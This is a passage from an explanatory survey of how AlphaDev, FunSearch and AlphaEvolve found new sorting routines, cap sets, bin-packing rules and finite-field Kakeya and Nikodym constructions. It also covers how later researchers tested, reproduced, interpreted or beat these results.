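For the input 9, 8, 7, the first step gives A = 9, B = 7 and C = 8, and the second puts 9 last and keeps m = 8. The standard network would now compare 8 with 7. AlphaDev's routine compares 9 with 7, puts 7 first and leaves 8 in the middle. The standard version has to copy m into a spare register before this step, because the step may overwrite m. AlphaDev's version can use the register that holds A, so it doesn't need the copy.

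### The copy move and lists of varying length

The "copy move" uses the same kind of reasoning in a network for eight items. At one point, three comparisons act on four values, and one output is the larger of B and min(A, C, D). Earlier steps guarantee that D is at least as large as min(A, C), so the minimum is the same without D. Leaving D out also saves one instruction.

AlphaDev made much larger savings on routines for lists of varying length.

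| Routine | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 items | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 items | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 items | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 items | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 items | 115 | 63 |

For up to four items, the human benchmark checks the length of the list and then runs a separate network for two, three or four items. AlphaDev's version also handles two items separately, but with a longer list it sorts the first three before checking whether there is a fourth. If there is, it runs a simplified routine that inserts the fourth item in its place among the other three.

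AlphaDev nearly halved the length of the routine for sorting up to four items, but when it trained for speed instead, its routine took only about 5% less time than the human benchmark. The human version is long mainly because it contains three complete networks, but it runs only one of them on any given list.

### Where the speedup comes from

People translated AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five items into C++ for a widely used sorting library. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) reported in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that sorting became up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 items. The 70% figure comes from lists of five items, which the new code sorts entirely, whereas it handles only a small part of a long sort.

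The measurements vary by processor and type of data. Sorting time for five 32-bit whole numbers fell by 71% on an Intel processor. For 262,144 of these numbers, it fell by 1.7% on an ARM processor but did not change significantly on an AMD processor. The new code was 1.2% slower at sorting 262,144 decimal (floating-point) numbers on the Intel processor.

Mankowitz and colleagues credit the improvement to both the swap move and the lack of branches, but their four-item results suggest that the lack of branches matters far more. AlphaDev saved no instructions on that routine, and the C++ version is five ordinary compare-and-swaps. The new code still cut the time by 57% to 75%, because the code it replaced used branches. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already proposed using branch-free code based on sorting networks for the small cases in quicksort, in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize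 Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015).

Removing the instruction may save almost no time on some processors. The programmer zeux (2023) timed the last two steps of the three-item network on an AMD processor, with and without the extra copy, and both versions took the same number of clock cycles. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, explain that modern processors carry out such a copy by relabelling registers, so it takes up space in the program but requires no calculation.

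Whether small routines help a larger sort also depends on the rest of the program. Justine Tunney (2023) found in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* that a simple quicksort ran 7% faster without them. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that using AlphaDev's routines for three to eight items made quicksort up to 1.25 times as fast on random lists of 10,000 items, but that the advantage shrank on longer lists.

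### Searching without a learned agent

A superoptimizer is a program that searches for the best possible sequence of instructions. Alexia Massalin introduced the name in 1987, and her program tried every sequence built from a limited set of instructions. Later superoptimizers made random changes to a program and kept those that helped. Mankowitz and colleagues built one of this second kind, AlphaDev-S, to see what learning added to AlphaDev. They gave it the same instructions and correctness test as AlphaDev, and at least as much computing time.

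AlphaDev-S changes, swaps or adds instructions and usually keeps a change if the program becomes shorter or sorts more items correctly. Starting from an empty program, it never found a working sorting routine. Starting from a good sorting network, it matched AlphaDev's program lengths for three, four and five items, and took less time. It did worse on lists of varying length, where it got stuck near its starting program even when that program was good. In the worst case it tried 31 trillion programs, compared with AlphaDev's 12 million.

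This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the proposer than the comparison of AlphaTensor with flip graphs did, because the representation and the correctness test stayed the same. For inputs of fixed size, search reached the shortest known programs without the learned agent, but only when it started from human work. Flip graphs also started from a correct human method. For inputs of varying length, learning did make a difference, though the comparison is less even because AlphaDev could optimize for running time, while AlphaDev-S had to optimize for program length and test its programs for speed at the end.

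Ullrich and Hack then showed that a search can build a routine from scratch without learning. Their program runs each unfinished routine on every ordering of the items at once. A useful step makes some of these orderings the same. For example, putting B and C in order reduces the six orderings of 1, 2, 3 to three. The search favours routines that leave the fewest distinct orderings, rejects any that lose a number, and keeps only one of any group with the same effect.

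On an ordinary computer, Ullrich and Hack's search took about a tenth of a second for three items, 2.4 seconds for four and 11 minutes for five. AlphaDev took about 6 minutes, 30 minutes and 17.5 hours, on far more powerful hardware. But Ullrich and Hack designed their shortcuts specifically for sorting and left out the instructions that load and store the numbers. They also did not attempt lists of varying length, where AlphaDev had its clearest advantage over AlphaDev-S.

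An exhaustive search can also show that no shorter routine exists. The shortest three-item routine has 11 instructions, not counting loads and stores, which is the same length as AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine without its loads and stores. Ullrich and Hack found all 5,602 routines of that length, but these use only 23 different combinations of instructions. Many differ only in the order of the instructions or the choice of registers. For four items, a two-week search found no routine shorter than the ordinary network's 20 instructions. AlphaDev had failed to beat this human benchmark because no shorter routine is possible with those instructions.

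### Shorter and faster routines

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved by brute force that no three-item routine has fewer than 17 instructions. Within two months, Neri (2023) published routines with 14 and 15 instructions in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. The 14-instruction routine uses a loop to repeat instructions without writing them twice. The 15-instruction routine has no branches. It makes three comparisons, combines the results into a number and uses it to look up in a small table where each item belongs.

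Neri's examples disprove the claim as worded, but Ullrich and Hack confirmed it for programs that use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves. The 15-instruction version uses other instructions, and its table doesn't count towards the length. Both results are correct because the shortest program depends on which instructions are allowed and what counts towards the length.

Neri also wrote a simple version in C that compiles to 18 instructions. That is one more than AlphaDev's, but it ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast in his tests. He doesn't claim the code is original and thinks someone had very likely written it before.

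Ullrich and Hack compared many of these routines on one machine. The times below are for routines that sort three items, run first alone and then inside quicksort. The researchers picked the best version from each source separately for each test.

| Three-item routine | Alone | In quicksort |
|---|---|---|
| Best of Ullrich and Hack's 5,602 | 5.8 ms | 759 ms |
| Handwritten, using simple swaps | 6.6 ms | 778 ms |
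| AlphaDev | 6.7 ms | 787 ms |
| Neri | 7.1 ms | 776 ms |
| Handwritten, with ordinary if-statements | 27.7 ms | 829 ms |

The 5,602 routines all have the same number of instructions, but the slowest took 10.9 ms when run alone, almost twice as long as the fastest. Length is therefore only a rough guide to speed, even for routines without branches, although Mankowitz and colleagues found a near-perfect correlation between the two across programs of different lengths.

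Using different instructions sped up sorting more than rearranging the same ones. Some x86 instructions compute a minimum or maximum directly. The ordinary three-item network took 5.29 ms when written with these, which is faster than every routine in the table, and a version found by search took 4.57 ms. The company Mimicry used instructions that handle several numbers at once and reported further speedups of up to three times in *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023). AlphaDev could not have found any of these routines because its game did not include the instructions they use.

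### A new idea or a local saving

The swap and copy moves are less strange than Mankowitz and Michi suggest by comparing them to AlphaGo's Move 37. They write that each "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". The swap move depends only on B being no larger than C, and a reader can check it in a few minutes by going through two cases. In the C++ version it became a helper function that sorts three items when the last two are already in order. The five-item routine uses this function three times.

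The published explanation made the trick harder to follow. Justine Tunney points out that the short listing in the announcement covers only the end of the three-item routine and does not sort by itself. The listing also mishandles some ties, turning 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2, although the full published routine handles them correctly.

The trick is easy to follow, but Tunney was not surprised that people had missed it for decades, because the unnecessary instruction looks as if it does something. Ullrich and Hack note that standard compiler optimizations cannot remove the instruction, because that requires reasoning about minimums and maximums. But neither point shows that specialists could not have found the trick, and a conventional search finds the same saving in a fraction of a second.

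The routine for up to four items is a better candidate for a new idea, because its whole plan differs from the benchmark's. Even so, AlphaDev found a good place to use a known method rather than a new method. The routine sorts some items and then inserts the next, as in insertion sort, which beginners learn.

AlphaDev's most inventive trick may be outside sorting, in a routine for decoding numbers stored in the VarInt format. Each byte holds seven bits of the number, and its top bit shows whether another byte follows. A decoder normally uses one instruction to test the top bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev's routine does both with one subtraction, taking 128 from the first byte and a correspondingly larger number from later ones. If the top bit was 1, the subtraction clears it, and the processor records whether this happened. The full routine has 27 instructions, compared with 31 in the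 human benchmark, and runs about three times as fast on single values.

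## Evolving short programs: FunSearch

FunSearch outputs a short Python function that generates a solution, which gives people more to study than the solutions that AlphaTensor and AlphaDev output. In one case, mathematicians who read such a function found a pattern that made the next search much more powerful. In another, researchers could read every line but still had to run experiments to find out what the function did.

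### Cap sets and the greedy skeleton

FunSearch's best-known results concern a problem related to the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three options. So each card corresponds to four digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three cards form a "set" if, in every feature, they are all the same or all different. Equivalently, the three cards' digits in each position add up to a multiple of 3.

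A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such triple. The largest has 20 cards, so any 21 cards include a "set", as Scientific American's *AI Beats Humans on Unsolved Math Problem* mentions. Mathematicians also study how large a cap set can be for strings of n digits. For n = 2 there are nine strings, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding any of the other five strings would complete a triple. For example, 22 would complete one with 00 and 11, because the three differ in both positions. The largest possible size is known only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 strings and about 10⁷⁶⁰ collections to consider.

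Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a fixed "skeleton" program that builds a cap set greedily. It gives every string a priority, then goes through the strings from highest to lowest priority, adding each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple. FunSearch uses the language model to evolve only the function that computes the priorities, rather than the whole program or the cap set itself.

The starting function gives every string the same priority, so the skeleton considers them in numerical order. For n = 2, it accepts 00 and 01, rejects 02, accepts 10 and 11, and rejects the rest. For n = 8, it accepts the 256 strings made only of 0s and 1s. A better priority function changes the order so that the skeleton accepts more strings.

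The skeleton enforces the rule, so the result is a valid cap set whatever numbers the function returns. A poor function just produces a small set. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such problems "hard-soft" and think FunSearch is likely to be most useful for them.

### The loop

Each prompt contains two earlier priority functions, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, and the language model makes four attempts at version 2. The evaluator inserts each new function into the skeleton, runs it and counts the strings in the resulting set. It discards functions that crash or exceed time or memory limits.

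FunSearch keeps ten separate populations, called islands, and takes both functions in a prompt from the same one. Every four hours it empties the five islands whose best scores are lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. This stops one early success from taking over the search while letting good programs spread.

A typical experiment generated about two million functions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating such an experiment with an open model would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400. They also tested which parts of the system mattered by removing some of them and running it on a problem closely related to cap sets. The full system solved the problem in two of five runs. It never solved it without the skeleton, without evolution or with only one island. With one earlier function in the prompt instead of two, it succeeded in one of five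 runs.

### Reading the 512-string cap set

For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings. The previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512.

The researchers then worked out what the set contained. The skeleton had added the strings in order of priority, which helped them notice a pattern that an arbitrary order would have hidden. The first 128 strings had no zeros, the next 256 had four non-zero digits each, and the last 128 had five.

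There are 256 eight-digit strings without a zero, so the set includes half of them. The researchers went back to the code to find out which half. With the positions numbered from 0 to 7, the code compares position 1 with 7, 2 with 6 and 3 with 5. The set contains exactly those zero-free strings in which at least two of these three pairs match.

The same idea helped to describe the other 384 strings but was not enough by itself. The researchers' cleaned-up version also lists 24 permitted patterns of non-zero positions for the strings with four non-zero digits, and eight patterns of zeros for those with five. They give no reason for these particular patterns, so part of the construction is still just a list. The ideas also have a human precedent. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call them "strikingly similar" to Raymond Hill's 1973 construction of the largest cap set for n = 6, which has 112 strings.

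### The symmetry

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows as n increases than about any single size. For large n, its size grows roughly like Cⁿ for some constant C. The strings of 0s and 1s show that C is at least 2, and in 2017 Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved that it is at most 2.756. Multiplying cap sets together produces larger ones, so every example gives a lower bound on C. The new 512-string set gives a bound of about 2.181, which is weaker than the 2.2180 already known.

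The best bounds come from the "admissible sets" introduced earlier, which are sets of strings made of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Each string describes how to combine small cap sets into a larger one, with each digit selecting one of three small sets. All the strings must have the same number of non-zero digits, but no two can have them in the same positions. For any three strings, there must be a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a non-zero digit.

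FunSearch found a full-size admissible set of 792 strings, each with 12 digits of which seven are non-zero. This raised the lower bound on C to 2.2184. The priority function behind it works roughly like this:

1. Start with a score of 0 and go through positions 0 to 11. At each one, take the remainder r when the position is divided by 4.
2. If the digit is 1, subtract 0.9 to the power r.
3. If the digit is 2, subtract 0.98 to the power 30 − r.
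4. Subtract the amount in step 3 again if this digit and the one four places back are both 1, or if this digit is 2 and the one four places back is not 0.

Counting back from the start of the string wraps round to the end, so position 0 is compared with position 8.

To make the code easier to read, the researchers evolved it further with a reward that subtracted a millionth of a point for each string the skeleton left out even though it ranked above some member of the set. They expected a function that relied less on the skeleton's filtering to show more of the set's structure. The new version was longer, but its regularities were easier to see.

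Both versions use only the remainder when the position is divided by 4, and each condition compares digits only within one of four groups: positions 0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; 2, 6 and 10; and 3, 7 and 11. Rotating the three digits in a group therefore never changes a string's priority.

The skeleton could still have accepted a string and rejected its rotation, so the researchers checked whether the set itself was symmetric. It contained every rotation of every string. They then guessed that larger symmetric sets existed and rewrote the skeleton to search only for these. The new skeleton represents each group of three digits by one of seven symbols and adds all the rotations automatically. For strings of 24 digits, this reduces the number of candidates from 282 billion to 5.8 million, before counting non-zero digits.

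| Admissible set | Symmetry imposed | Lower bound on C |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | – | 2.2180 |
| 12 digits, 792 strings | No | 2.2184 |
| 15 digits, 3,003 strings | Yes | 2.2195 |
| 21 digits, 43,596 strings | Yes | 2.2200 |
| 24 digits, 237,984 strings | Yes | 2.2202 |

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis credits Ellenberg with spotting the symmetry. He considers this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who include Ellenberg, describe spotting the symmetry as the team's work.

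Fewer than 1% of full-size sets with 12 digits have this symmetry. Yet of five test runs, three succeeded, and all three produced a symmetric set. FunSearch favours short functions, and a function that treats positions alike can be shorter than one that handles each separately.

A reader can learn from the code which positions belong together, but not why 0.9 and 0.98 are good numbers to use or why a full-size set exists at all. Ellenberg's slides for a talk, *Machine Learning and Pure Mathematics*, also list structure that FunSearch seems to miss. It uses the fact that positions can be reordered, but not the much larger family of symmetries that mix digits from different positions. It also doesn't seem to discover how to multiply two cap sets together. Ellenberg's own "well-chosen" starting functions did not improve its performance. He adds that the mathematician Eric Naslund has since beaten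 FunSearch's bound on C.

### Packing bins

FunSearch's other main result was for online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next item arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. "First fit" puts an item in the first bin with room for it, and "best fit" chooses the bin that will have the least space left over. Starting from best fit, FunSearch evolved a function that scores each bin.

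The table shows how many more bins each method used than a theoretical minimum. In the first four rows, bins hold 150 units and item sizes are spread evenly from 20 to 100. In the other three, bins hold 100 and sizes follow a Weibull distribution, clustering around 40.

| Item sizes | Number of items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
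| Evenly spread | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Evenly spread | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Evenly spread | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch trained one function for each distribution. The function for evenly spread sizes is a list of thresholds. A bin scores 4 if the item would leave at most 2 units of space, 3 for at most 3, 2 for at most 5 and 1 for at most 7. Scores for gaps between 7 and 21 range from 0.9 to 0.98, and any larger gap scores 0.99. An empty bin is always available and scores 0.99, so the function never places an item where it would leave a gap between 7 and 21.

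Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when one open bin has 65 units left and another has 100. Best fit uses the first bin and leaves 15 units that nothing can fill, since the smallest item is 20. FunSearch's function uses the second and leaves 50, which a later item may fill well. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described this strategy in the original FunSearch paper.

### Do the packing rules generalize?

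Best fit needs no advance information about item sizes, whereas FunSearch's functions were each trained on one distribution. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested performance on other distributions by comparing five hand-designed rules with five produced using language models, three by FunSearch, on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets.

Best fit came first overall, with an average excess of 5.85%. The threshold function came second, although it did not win any dataset outright. FunSearch's Weibull function came last, with an average excess of 113.21%, meaning it used more than twice the minimum number of bins. On new problems from its own distribution, it still did far better than best fit. Adjusting the constants in FunSearch's functions made little difference to their overall results.

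These findings don't contradict the original figures. Romera-Paredes and colleagues showed that the functions worked with more items, but did not test them on other distributions. Others have reproduced the gain on evenly spread item sizes. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a separate implementation of the method beat best fit, and *X-evolve* (2025) reports results comparable to FunSearch's with only about 100 calls to a language model.

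### Readable but hard to interpret

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) went through the functions line by line. They distinguish reading a program from interpreting it, which means understanding its behaviour well enough to predict how it will perform. The threshold function was fairly easy to interpret, and many of its lines never affect the result.

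The Weibull function is only a few lines long, but its last step subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out the effect from the code, so they ran the function alongside "worst fit", which uses the emptiest open bin, and compared the two item by item. They found that the function uses a bin that fits exactly if there is one. Otherwise, it roughly follows worst fit, but opens a new bin rather than leave a gap smaller than about 20, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. They conclude that they had to study the function much as they would have studied a black box.

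They then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The rule puts each item in the bin where it fits most tightly if that leaves a gap of at most a. Otherwise, it leaves a gap of at least b, opening a new bin if necessary. With a = 5 and b = 24, the rule used on average 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's threshold function on evenly spread sizes. A version for the Weibull distribution beat FunSearch's by 0.12%. Finding good values for a and b took minutes on a laptop. The rule has to be retuned for each distribution, and like FunSearch's functions, it can do worse than best fit when there are few items.

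Herrmann and Pallez also doubt that FunSearch solved an established open problem here. They found no earlier work on algorithms designed for these distributions, and suspect that nobody had thought the question important. They admit that knowing that a rule better than best fit existed may have helped them find their own, which is a real but modest contribution from FunSearch. The packing idea seems human enough once stated, but the Weibull function has an unhuman form even though it is written in ordinary Python.

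### How much mathematics does the model use?

Davis's main criticism is that the language model shows very little mathematical understanding. The prompt contains two functions and a request for a similar one. It does not include the skeleton or the evaluator, and only the evolutionary loop steers the search towards large cap sets. He argues that even a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no opportunity to use it.

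Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree. They believe the model makes little use of context and describe it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". The cap-set function has a one-line description of its purpose that mentions the cap set, so Davis goes slightly too far when he writes that the model is never told what problem it is working on. But that line doesn't explain what a cap set is or how the skeleton uses the priorities.

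The language model's training affects how easily FunSearch finds a program, in at least some cases. Ellenberg and colleagues report that FunSearch often finds a test for prime numbers in the first round, but has much more trouble finding a test for whether a number is five less than a prime. The second task is hardly more complex, but a model is much less likely to have seen code for it.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also replaced the model with random changes to the code, keeping the skeleton, the evaluator and the evolutionary method. This experiment changes only the proposer, whereas AlphaTensor and FunSearch differ in other ways too. The task was to find the full-size symmetric set with 15 digits. Davis obtained exact figures for FunSearch's best run, which started 1,161 points short of the target. It was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548, and it reached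 the target after about 1.7 million. The random version needed more than a million programs to get within 800 points of the target, and it never got closer than 240 in 50 million.

The model therefore made the search far more efficient, even though the researchers had tuned the random changes so that they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. The result is evidence that the model was good at writing plausible code, but it doesn't show that the model understood cap sets. It also doesn't show whether the model is the reason the code is readable.

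Davis also thinks a more sophisticated skeleton might work better, for example one whose priorities depend on the strings already chosen. The researchers had tried this without improving their results. He rejects their suggestion that FunSearch succeeds because it looks for the shortest program that produces an object. A very short program could find the largest cap set by trying every collection of strings, but it would take impossibly long. His correction is fair, since FunSearch needs programs that are both short and quick to run.

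### Later use

Davis expected FunSearch to be among the most niche and least promising uses of AI in mathematics. By 2026 the general approach had spread widely, mainly through AlphaEvolve. Omar Fawzi (2026, *FunSearch*), another member of the original team, has used the approach to look for short proofs that a polynomial never falls below a given value. In preliminary work, he and Mostafa Taheri used open models on local computers and found a more concise proof for a problem from quantum information. Google DeepMind also reports, in an update to Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023, *FunSearch*), using the method in programming contests where people write the main program and the model evolves the function that guides it. Some of the resulting solutions beat those of the top percentile of competitors.

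Ellenberg and colleagues rebuilt FunSearch for mathematicians without access to large computers or expertise in machine learning. They tested seven language models on three problems, with eight short runs for each model and problem. No run matched the best known results. The largest cap set they found for n = 8 had 448 strings. Their largest set of points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle had 96 points, compared with 110 found by another machine-learning method.

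More expensive models were not reliably better. Two models costing less than a dollar per run found the 448-string cap sets, while the most expensive, at $20 per run, reached only 397 strings. Longer runs did not help either. With one of the cheap models, the best of eight short runs, which cost $4 in total, beat a single $25 long run on all three problems. Ellenberg and colleagues suggest that the model may be too strongly influenced by its own earlier functions, which keep reappearing in the prompts.

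## Evolving whole programs: AlphaEvolve in mathematics

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's basic loop but lets the language model rewrite much more code and gives it much more information about the problem. Mathematicians have used it on dozens of problems since 2025. Some of the programs it produced amount to a formula that a person can read and prove correct. Others are long search routines that people rarely read, because only the object they find matters.

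### The loop

The user supplies a working program, however crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes the evaluation code, which AlphaEvolve cannot edit. Novikov and colleagues describe a loop with four steps:

1. Pick a program from a database of scored programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and anything the user wants to add, such as equations, advice or a published paper.
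3. Ask a language model for edits. Each edit gives a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it with.
4. Apply the edits, run the new program and store it with its scores.

AlphaEvolve runs new programs on easy tests first, and only the promising ones go on to harder tests. This saves computing time, since a single evaluation can take 100 hours of computing. The faster of its two language models generates most of the ideas, and the stronger one occasionally generates better ones.

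| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions and literature |
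| Scores | One | One or more |

The longer prompt partly answers Davis's complaint that FunSearch gave its language model no opportunity to use mathematics. The benefit of a more capable model seems to depend on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less for the same amount of text. On a fairly simple inequality, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but beat the published bound for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, described below, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in a cheap model sometimes worked better than using only expensive ones, perhaps because the cheap model's ideas were more varied.

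### Search mode and generalizer mode

In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for one good object, such as a packing of 11 shapes. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and starts from the best object found so far. Its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore produce a program that runs millions of trials that each take little compute, which removes most of the speed advantage that simple methods like hill climbing have over FunSearch.

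The final object usually comes from a chain of programs. Early programs make large changes to a poor object, and later ones make fine adjustments once it is good. Reading the last program explains little, because it only had to improve the object that earlier programs produced.

In generalizer mode, the program must build an object for any size n and is scored across many sizes. A table of special cases doesn't help with sizes it leaves out, so the program needs a general rule. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve generalized better when they showed it its best solutions for small n only. A rule that works at every tested size can still fail at an untested one, so it needs a proof.

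So the same system can produce readable or unreadable code, depending on the problem and what the evaluator rewards. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits symmetric objects, which tend to have short descriptions, while evolved searches suit objects with little symmetry.

### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some solved and some open. They reported every problem they tried, including those on which they spent little time. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the four mathematicians started a new problem every day or two for a few months. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. In an earlier trial by Novikov and colleagues on just over 50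 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

These figures are hard to interpret as a success rate, because for some of the problems where AlphaEvolve only matched the known answer, that answer is already the best possible. The improvements also tend to be small. In one problem, the goal is to find a function that spreads out as evenly as possible when it is combined with itself in a certain way, and a smaller number means a more even spread. A simple formula gives π/2, or about 1.571, which people once believed was optimal. Numerical searches had brought this down to 1.5099, and AlphaEvolve reached 1.5053. Mathematicians have only proved that the number can't be below 1.28.

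AlphaEvolve does best when the score rises gradually as a solution improves. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the touching cylinders would have given the search little guidance, so the researchers scored the distances between them, which worked better and faster.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that need only the right combination of standard ideas, but that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Gómez-Serrano, one of the four authors, told Quanta that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas his team took a day or two without being experts in many of the fields. It is easier to judge that a result was within reach after seeing the solution, but the Kakeya problem offers some direct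 evidence for the claim.

### The Kakeya sets

The finite-field Kakeya problem is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. In three dimensions, each point has three coordinates, which are whole numbers modulo a prime p. There are p³ points in total and p on each line.

AlphaEvolve found several new constructions in generalizer mode. One has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points and works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, it uses 53 of the 125 points. The best published bound had the same first two terms, so the improvement is only in the small terms after them.

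Most of the set consists of the points (x, y, z) for which these two numbers are both squares modulo p, with g = (p − 1)/4:

- y + x² + g + z
- y + x² + g − z

About half of all numbers are squares modulo p, so about a quarter of the points qualify. The set contains a line in every direction in which x changes. Setting x = t along such a line turns both expressions into t² plus a multiple of t plus a constant. With the right starting point for the line, both constants complete the square, so each expression has the form (t + k)² and every point on the line belongs to the set. Two smaller pieces within the plane x = 0 contain lines in the remaining directions, and g affects only how much the pieces overlap.

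AlphaEvolve supplied the code for this set but no proof of its size. Georgiev and colleagues gave the code to Deep Think, a Google DeepMind reasoning system, which derived a formula for the size and a proof. They checked the formula against the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, then formalized the proof in Lean. The proof is long, but it uses fairly elementary counting, and Lean's library already contained everything it needed.

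The four-dimensional case was harder. AlphaEvolve found a set of about p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 points, with an error term that grows like p to the power 3/2. Deep Think traced this irregular term to elliptic curves in its proof. This argument was too advanced for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the actual sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand.

The researchers then found that the set, though reached by an unhuman route, was close in form and idea to one that specialists had already published. After trivial changes of variable, the two sets agree exactly outside a three-dimensional slice and are fairly similar inside it. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, though its language models' training data may have included it. They think ordinary numerical experiments could also have led to the set, but would have taken a lot of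 time.

### The Nikodym sets

A Nikodym set must contain, for every point in the space, a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. Each coordinate takes q values, where q is a prime or a power of a prime. Mathematicians expect such sets to need nearly all the points, so the challenge is to find how many can be left out. In *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, Tao (2025) traces what each participant contributed.

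In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve removed eight surfaces, each made up of points (x, y, xⁱy), for i from −4 to 4 except 0. Each surface has about q² points, which suggested that about 8q² points could be removed. Deep Think replaced the 4 with a variable and estimated that about 2q² log q points could be removed, where log is the natural logarithm. Its output included the caveat that the argument was not rigorous.

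The mathematicians saw that they could prove this estimate without surfaces, by removing points at random. If they remove each point with probability just under 2(log q)/q, a line of about q points survives intact with probability just over 1/q². About q² lines pass through any given point, so for large q, every point almost certainly has a surviving line through it.

Quadratic surfaces can do better than random points, but high-degree surfaces have no advantage. A typical surface of degree D misses a line with the same probability that shuffling D cards leaves no card in its original place. This probability is 1/2 for degree 2 and 1/3 for degree 3, and it approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, for high degrees. Removing q² random points also leaves a line intact with a probability of about 0.37. The calculation for quadratic surfaces suggested that about 2.89q² log q points could be removed.

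When the mathematicians asked Deep Think to carry out this calculation, it found a problem. A quadratic equation usually has two solutions or none, so most lines through a point on a removed quadratic surface meet that surface again somewhere else and are not available. Tao got around this by putting back some removed points at random and repairing the few places that still failed. This let him prove that about 2.44q² log q points can be removed when q is odd. The result beats the random method and is a new record when q is a large prime. The figure of 2.89 remains a conjecture.

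None of Tao's final modifications came from an AI system, and he wrote the proof himself. But he says the AI-generated constructions and rough arguments were instrumental in finding it. AlphaEvolve's surfaces were too complicated to be the best answer, and were useful mainly as a source of the idea of removing surfaces.

### What a hint can do

In a two-dimensional version of the problem, a small hint greatly changed the result. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q³ᐟ² points. Georgiev and colleagues first ran AlphaEvolve without this information, and it left out only on the order of q log q points. When they repeated the experiment and told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q³ᐟ² points, and eventually it matched the known size. For q = 10,201, q³ᐟ² is about 1.03 million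 and q log q is about 94,000.

The hint contained no method, so it may have helped by steering the language model away from ideas that could never save enough points. Herrmann and Pallez thought that knowing a better rule existed had helped them similarly with bin packing. However, the mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer pointed out to Tao that the construction is a special case of one already published.

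More detailed advice also helped. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that an insightful suggestion in the prompt almost always improved the result. AlphaEvolve tended to get as much as it could out of the advice while keeping its gist. An expert's suggestion can shape the whole search, which makes it harder to say whose idea a result contains. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that even encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help, though the team doesn't know why.

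### Setting goals and reading results

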